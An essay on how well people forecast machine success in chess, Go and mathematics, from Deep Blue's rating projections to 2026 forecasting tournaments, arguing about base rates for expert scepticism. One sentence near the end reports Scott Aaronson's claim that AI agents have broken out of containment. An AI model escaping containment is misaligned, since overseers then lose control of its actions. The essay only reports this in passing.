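Pierre Nolot, who commented on the article for its French edition, objected that the designers wrote only of a serious challenge to the champion, although their own numbers implied that a player rated 3,400 would beat one rated 2,800 by about 24–1 in a 25-game match. His arithmetic was right, since the Elo formula gives 24.2 points out of 25. He thought this result absurd and therefore doubted the machine, and he advised Kasparov to worry more about the young grandmasters Ivanchuk and Gelfand. Hsu replied in the newsgroup discussion *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American* (Alliot, 1990) that the figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that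 the team had reservations about it.

Deep Blue's score in the 1997 match implies a rating some 200 points below the rule's prediction, but six games are too few to reject the prediction. The 1996 match is stronger evidence against it. The rule gives a machine that searches 100 million positions a second a rating of about 3,050 on the international scale. Such a machine should have scored nearly five points out of six against Kasparov, who was rated around 2,800. Deep Blue scored two, which implies a rating of about 2,680. Its speed only doubled between the matches, which should add less than 80 points under the rule, but the two scores imply a gain of about 200. Luck and the grandmaster's work on Deep Blue's chess knowledge may each explain part of the difference.

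Experiments had supported the figure of 200 points a ply. Beginning with Ken Thompson's machine Belle in 1982, programmers had played copies of the same program against each other, with one copy searching a ply deeper. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) found that the deeper copy usually scored about 80 per cent, equivalent to about 240 points. They argued that each further ply was worth less than the one before, but that the programs made so many errors at these depths that they hid the effect.

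Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, found that most earlier experiments had used far too few games to settle the matter, often 20 or fewer for each pair of depths, and estimated that at least 1,000 were needed. He ran 17,150 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. As the search got deeper, the copy with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, and the trend was statistically significant. Nobody had this result in 1990, but the designers were extending a rule that programmers had observed at modest depths to searches of 14 or 15 plies.

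Others assumed smaller gains. Robinson (1995) estimated that doubling a machine's speed added about 40 rating points above 2,500, but warned against the overconfidence that had led computer scientists to lose their bets with Levy. Speed doubled about eight times between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, which implies a gain of about 320 points. Starting from 2,500 on the international scale, that gives 2,820, which was Kasparov's rating in 1997.

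In 1996 the programmer John Stanback posted a more pessimistic table in a newsgroup discussion started by Jouni Uski. He assumed that the first doubling from 1,000 positions a second added 70 points and that each later doubling added about 10 per cent less than the one before. That put Deep Blue at 2,763. Under this assumption, the gains could never total more than 700 points, so Stanback's program would have stayed below 2,900 on any computer, however fast. The limit applies only to gains from speed, and today's programs are far above it partly because their software is much better.

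The designers were also wrong about how soon they could build the machine. They planned for it to search a billion positions a second in 1992, but in 1996 it searched a tenth of that. In the Scientific American interview that year, the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project had taken longer than expected. Murray Campbell, a designer, added that readers had misinterpreted a graph in the 1990 article and overlooked its careful qualifications. That is a fair defense of the rating projection, but the article also said the designers believed their machine would prevail, perhaps in 1992. They had projected such a large margin over Kasparov that Deep Blue could fall well short of it and still win.

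Levy's trend line avoided some of these problems because it measured progress by the year, so the record he extended already included the effects of delays, better software and disappointing returns from speed. A cruder trend line is about as accurate. Hsu and colleagues noted that a program first reached the level of an average tournament player, a rating of around 1500, in 1966, and that Belle passed 2200 in 1983. A straight line through those two points reaches Kasparov's 1997 rating in 1998, or in about 2000 after correcting for the American rating scale.

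### What counts as defeating the champion

All these errors depend on treating May 1997 as the right date. When Whitley put the Edmonton question to the newsgroup in 1993, one reader asked whether "defeat" meant a single game or a match. He guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. Another chose 1996 for a game but "never" for a match, reasoning that no champion would agree to a match after losing a game to machines that were visibly improving. A third guessed 1993 for a game and 2003 for a match.

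Two of the three forecasters correctly named 1996 as the year a computer would win a game, which Deep Blue first did that February. All three badly overestimated how much longer a match win would take, which was 15 months. Another reader had already said that a champion would agree to play for a large sum of money.

Hyatt, who had answered the original survey, recalled that people in Edmonton were thinking of a match in which a computer would "become" world champion. He took it for granted that the best programs of 1993 could win at least one game out of 20 against Kasparov. A 20-game match is a much stricter test than the six-game match Deep Blue won, because the standard error on a player's share of the points falls from about 0.15 over six games to about 0.08 over 20.

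The 1997 result surprised people who had made their forecasts only weeks earlier. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to Schaeffer and Plaat. That April, Keene (1997) predicted in *Mind-bending* that Kasparov would win 4–2, the same score he had correctly predicted for the 1996 match. Vladimir Kramnik was sure that Kasparov would win both matches, and in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) he still held that Kasparov had been much the stronger player in 1997.

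Levy took a middle position after the match. *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess* (Levy, 1997) ranked Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. In an online discussion that October, Crocker (1997) argued that Simon and Newell's prediction had still not come true, because IBM had built Deep Blue specifically to beat Kasparov and the machine would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the title.

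If these judgements are right, the match came a little before machines were really better than the champion. Clear superiority came in the middle of the next decade. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* dates it to 2005 for a program on an ordinary home computer, which fits the match results of 2005 and 2006. Kramnik thought that people had no chance at all by around 2010. Using 2005 changes the verdict on almost everyone:

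| What counts as defeat | Year | Hsu (1994) | Kasparov (1999) | Edmonton median (2000) | Edmonton mean (2005) | Levy (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One game at tournament time controls | 1996 | −2 | +3 | +4 | +9 | +18 |
| One match | 1997 | −3 | +2 | +3 | +8 | +17 |
| Clear superiority | 2005 | −11 | −6 | −5 | 0 | +9 |

By the last standard, the mean Edmonton forecast was exactly right and the median was five years too early. Hsu's forecast was 11 years too early by that standard, but only slightly too early if the test is a match. Levy's forecast was too late by every standard.

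Kasparov's ten-year forecast would even have been correct by this standard, because no machine was clearly better than him before late 1999. But he had said that he would go on outwitting computers, and he lost a match to one in 1997, so that is the fairer date to use for his forecast.

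## From one champion's mistake to a base rate for AI

In late 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published a short story about a small-town chess player who refuses to believe that anyone could be much better at chess than he is. He aimed it at people who doubt that a machine could be far more intelligent than they are. In a forum discussion of the story, one reader wondered whether anyone had seriously claimed that machines would never reliably beat people at chess. Another quoted Kasparov's "never" from the French interview. When a commenter on a different site used the same quotation in an argument about AI, someone replied that Deep Blue was now switched off and had done nothing since.

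In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had just solved several problems about the motion of fluids with the help of AI models, wrote, "This is a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment." Scientific American explained the phrase as a reference to a major change in thinking about machine intelligence. Wright (2026), in *NYU Mathematician Embroiled in AI Controversy Says the Machines Have Won*, put Kasparov first in a series of surprises, followed by Go, poetry, fluent conversation and now mathematics.

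The reasoning behind these comparisons depends on two premises: that the best people in a field have usually underestimated what machines would do there, and that experts who doubt AI today are in the same position. If both are true, these experts' doubts deserve less weight than their standing would normally give them. The base rate is the share of past experts who were wrong, and the reference class is the contests they misjudged.

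### Go and checkers

Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, played five games against Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. He had judged the program by its games five months earlier against Fan Hui, the European champion, and it had become much stronger since. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, announced during Lee's match that AlphaGo could not beat him, but he lost to it 3–0 in May 2017.

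Go programmers were surprised too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms, but it took only two.

In checkers, by contrast, Marion Tinsley beat the program Chinook when they played in London in 1992, with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. He had lost fewer than ten serious games since 1950 and was confident, joking that his programmer, the Lord, was better than Chinook's, Jonathan Schaeffer. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws and died the following year, so nobody knows whether Chinook would have beaten him.

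Mikhail Botvinnik, world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, correctly expected that machines would eventually reach the top in chess, and he spent many years developing a chess program. But he wanted it to choose moves the way a master does, and it never became a serious competitor. The programs that succeeded relied on search.

In all five matches the champion expected to win. Tinsley in 1992 and Kasparov in 1989 did, but Lee, Ke and Kasparov in 1997 lost. That is three errors out of five, but the figure means little because a champion who always expects to win the next match will be right until he loses, and after that there is seldom any point in another match. His record therefore ends with a mistake, which is the forecast people quote, however many correct forecasts came before it.

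### How a tally reaches 100 per cent

Lists of failed predictions have the same problem on a larger scale. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a forum essay, opens with several famous ones, including Wilbur Wright's admission that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he told Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. A commenter asked how anyone could call experts overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The essay's author agreed and withdrew the charge against the scientists he had in mind, because he did not know how their other predictions had turned out. He kept the narrower criticism that people who say the future is very hard to predict cannot also be sure that a technology is more than fifty years away.

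Some forecasts about computer chess were accurate, but hardly anyone repeats them. The reader who quoted Kasparov in the discussion of Yudkowsky's story also linked to a 1982 magazine report on a computer chess tournament, where most participants expected a machine to become world champion by 2000 or shortly afterwards. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the program Sargon, predicted it would take fifteen years, which was right to within about a year.

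"Never" predictions distort the count even when every prediction is remembered. Suppose that in 2000 someone asks twenty experts, each from a different field, when a machine will beat the best people in their field. Ten answer "never" and ten answer "not before 2020". Suppose also that the two groups are equally good judges, and that by 2026 machines have won in four of each group's ten fields, two before 2020 and two after.

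| Answer in 2000 | Wrong by 2026 | Right by 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| "Not before 2020" | 2 | 8 | 0 |

All four settled "never" predictions are wrong, an error rate of 100 per cent. The rate would still be 100 per cent if machines never won in any of the other six fields, because those predictions would never be settled. Across both groups, six of the 14 settled forecasts are wrong, or 43 per cent. If people forget the eight experts who were right, they will again count only errors, six out of six.

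A fairer measure for the first group is the share of its predictions that failed within a given time, here four out of ten in 26 years. Medical researchers use a similar measure when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Some "never" predictions can be confirmed. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, and physics rules out perpetual motion. Kasparov had no such proof about chess, and people who doubt AI today rarely offer one.

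### Skill at a task and knowledge of machines

Kasparov understood chess better than anyone, but his forecast also depended on how fast chips would improve and how quickly IBM's engineers could fix faults, which he had no special reason to know. A doctor or novelist who doubts that AI will match people in medicine or fiction may be in a similar position. An AI researcher with the same doubts differs from Kasparov because AI progress is their field. Researchers can still be wrong, as Coulom's guess about Go shows, but Kasparov's mistake is poor evidence of how reliable their forecasts are.

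Chess also suits machines unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Programmers can therefore quickly find out whether a change has helped, and few jobs give such clear feedback.

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program would beat everyone at chess. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. His mistake in 1979 was to treat chess as a test of general intelligence, and anyone who takes Deep Blue's victory as a guide to AI in general comes close to repeating it.

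### Mathematics in 2026

The obvious reply is that AI has moved far beyond games. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem with a $1 million prize, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The strategy came from people, and Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's team relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

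Few forecasters expected this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of roughly that stature. Their median answer was about 2054, some 28 years too late. The Edmonton median for chess was only about three years too late, although people made those forecasts eight years before the event and the AI researchers made theirs less than two years before. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert was more optimistic, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

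These results support giving sceptical forecasts less weight, but not quite for the reason the Kasparov argument gives. The people who answered 2054 were AI researchers judging machines, and they had no standing in mathematics to defend, so pride in one's own field cannot explain their error.

Some people closer to mathematics also misjudged it. On 28 August 2026, Schneier and Rafi wrote in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution eleven days later. Their statement was a description of the present, not a forecast. They also expected mathematicians to keep their place, explicitly in the short term, and that expectation remains unresolved.

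The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues thought the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Problems. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he writes that both have now happened, that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes, and that he himself was wrong. Unlike Kasparov, who said "never", Aaronson had at least named events that would change his mind.

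How far mathematics extends the reference class is debatable. It resembles chess in that a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a system can find out whether it has succeeded without a person's judgement. But chess has a fixed set of legal moves, while a mathematician may have to invent new concepts to make any progress. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala drew a related distinction in 2012, quoted in *Overconfident Pessimism*, between "grind", the steady work of many engineers, and "insight", whose timing is much harder to predict. They gave the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP, two famous mathematical questions, as examples of insight. In the Navier–Stokes case, much of the insight seems to have come from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose strategy departed radically from the usual methods.

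P versus NP is the question, still open, of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who has studied it for decades, believes the answer is no, but he sees no good approach to a proof and does not expect one in his lifetime. His forecast sounds like Kasparov's, but it has a deadline, though a vague one, so it can turn out to be right. Counting Fortnow's forecast as another expert's mistake now would assume what the base rate is supposed to show.

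### Forecasts with a score

Forecasting tournaments avoid most of the problems with collected quotations, because the organisers write down every answer before anyone knows the outcome. The largest relevant one began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Four concerned tests of AI:

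| Test | Chance superforecasters gave the actual result | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. They are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

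Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by much less, which counts against discounting expert doubts in favour of outsiders' views. An earlier contest, in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had people forecast AI test scores from 2021 to 2023, gave a similar result. The actual scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, when the machine-learning researchers had improved.

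The people in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green energy, so they did not underestimate technology in general either. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, just as Levy had been less accurate about chess computers than his own trend line.

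More recent forecasts of AI have also been too low. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. At the time, AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecast as 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

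Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's. AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd argued for short timelines before he scored these forecasts, and he chose which ones to discuss, so the tournament is better evidence. But he also counts his own misses, and in the two largest he expected slower progress than occurred.

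### Predictions that came too early

Optimists have a poor record too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. Only the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so its 80 per cent failure rate has the same weakness as a list of sceptics' blunders.

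A deadline can also make a forecast look worse than it is. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared 2025 with their own scenario, in which AI advances to superintelligence in about three years. They found that measurable progress ran at roughly 65 per cent of the pace they had described, so a year's worth of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. In July 2026 they raised the 65 per cent figure to about 75 per cent.

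The direction of the error seems to depend on what people were forecasting. The dates predicted for AI's progress in games, exams and mathematical problems have recently tended to be too late, while those for driverless cars, radiology and office work have more often been too early. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic output so far. This matters for the largest open question put to the institute's panel, which is when AI will outperform nearly all professionals at most of their desk work. Among experts who expect this to happen this century, the median date is 2050. The errors about games, exams and mathematics are a reason to move that date earlier, but the errors about practical work make it hard to say by how much.
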